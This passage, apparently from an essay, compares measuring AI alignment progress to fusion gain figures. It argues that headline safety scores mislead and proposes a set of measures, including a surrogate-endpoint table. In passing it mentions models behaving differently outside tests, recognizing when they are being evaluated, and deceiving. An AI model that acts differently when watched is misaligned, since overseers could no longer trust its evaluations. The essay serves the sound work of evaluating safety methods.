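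A method may do worse in a deployed system than it did on that score, for several reasons. The task may change, and the best method that Anthropic's agents found did much worse on coding. The model may change too, and gains on small models did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. There may also be no answer key, because people want to use strong models on questions that nobody can already answer. The model may behave differently outside a test, and the people running it may miss warnings. Hendrycks and Mazeika count alarm fatigue, stolen models and competitive pressure among the risks at this stage.

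Safety methods can also make a model less useful, much as running a fusion plant uses up some of the electricity it generates. Chen and colleagues' ten best methods all lowered scores for following instructions. If a safety method makes a product noticeably worse, a developer may weaken the method or leave it out. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore count reducing the drawbacks of safety features as a contribution to safety, even if the features work no better.

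An engineer can get from one fusion gain to the next by multiplying by a measured efficiency. Alignment researchers cannot do this, because the loss depends on the task. The agents' method lost about 3 per cent of its score when it was moved to mathematics and about half when it was moved to coding. No one has measured the loss on tasks that have no answer key.

Alignment researchers can still avoid the kind of confusion that arose over ITER's gain factor of ten. Anyone who quotes the agents' best score of 0.97 should name the task and the two models, and also report the results on an unseen task and on a production model. As with JET's gain of 0.95, a reader who sees only the highest number will think the work is much further along than it is.

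### What a sensible set of measures would contain

Alignment research needs measures, because people who cannot tell a failed method from a successful one will keep paying for both. But it has no basis yet for a single number like the triple product. A combined score would have to weigh deception against, say, resistance to jailbreaks, and no theory supplies the weights. It would also give developers one target to optimize. A set of measures would be less convenient but harder to misread. It would include:

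- several tests for each kind of failure, including at least one that the method's developers have never seen
- the method's effect on general ability and usefulness
- the models, tasks and kinds of training for which researchers have checked the score
- an estimate of how often the model recognizes that it is in a test
- results from testers whom the developer does not control
- a record of failures in real use, so that researchers can check which scores predicted them
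- the requirements that no score covers

Others have proposed parts of this. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for paired measurements of safety and ability, and offer X-Risk Sheets, a form for analyzing how research bears on existential risk. They also warn that safety work could create a false sense of security. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real cases to propose a framework for limiting the harm from overemphasizing metrics. Chen and colleagues' tests of ten failures come closest to a working version of the first item, but the researchers did not check whether better scores led to fewer problems in use.

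Medicine offers the best example of how to record where a measure is valid. US law requires the FDA to publish a *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, which drug developers can consult before they plan a trial. The law distinguishes markers known to predict a benefit from those only reasonably likely to. An equivalent table for alignment would list each benchmark, the failure it is supposed to predict and the evidence that it does. Researchers could start filling it in now for failures that have already occurred in use, by comparing models' pre-release scores with what went wrong afterwards.
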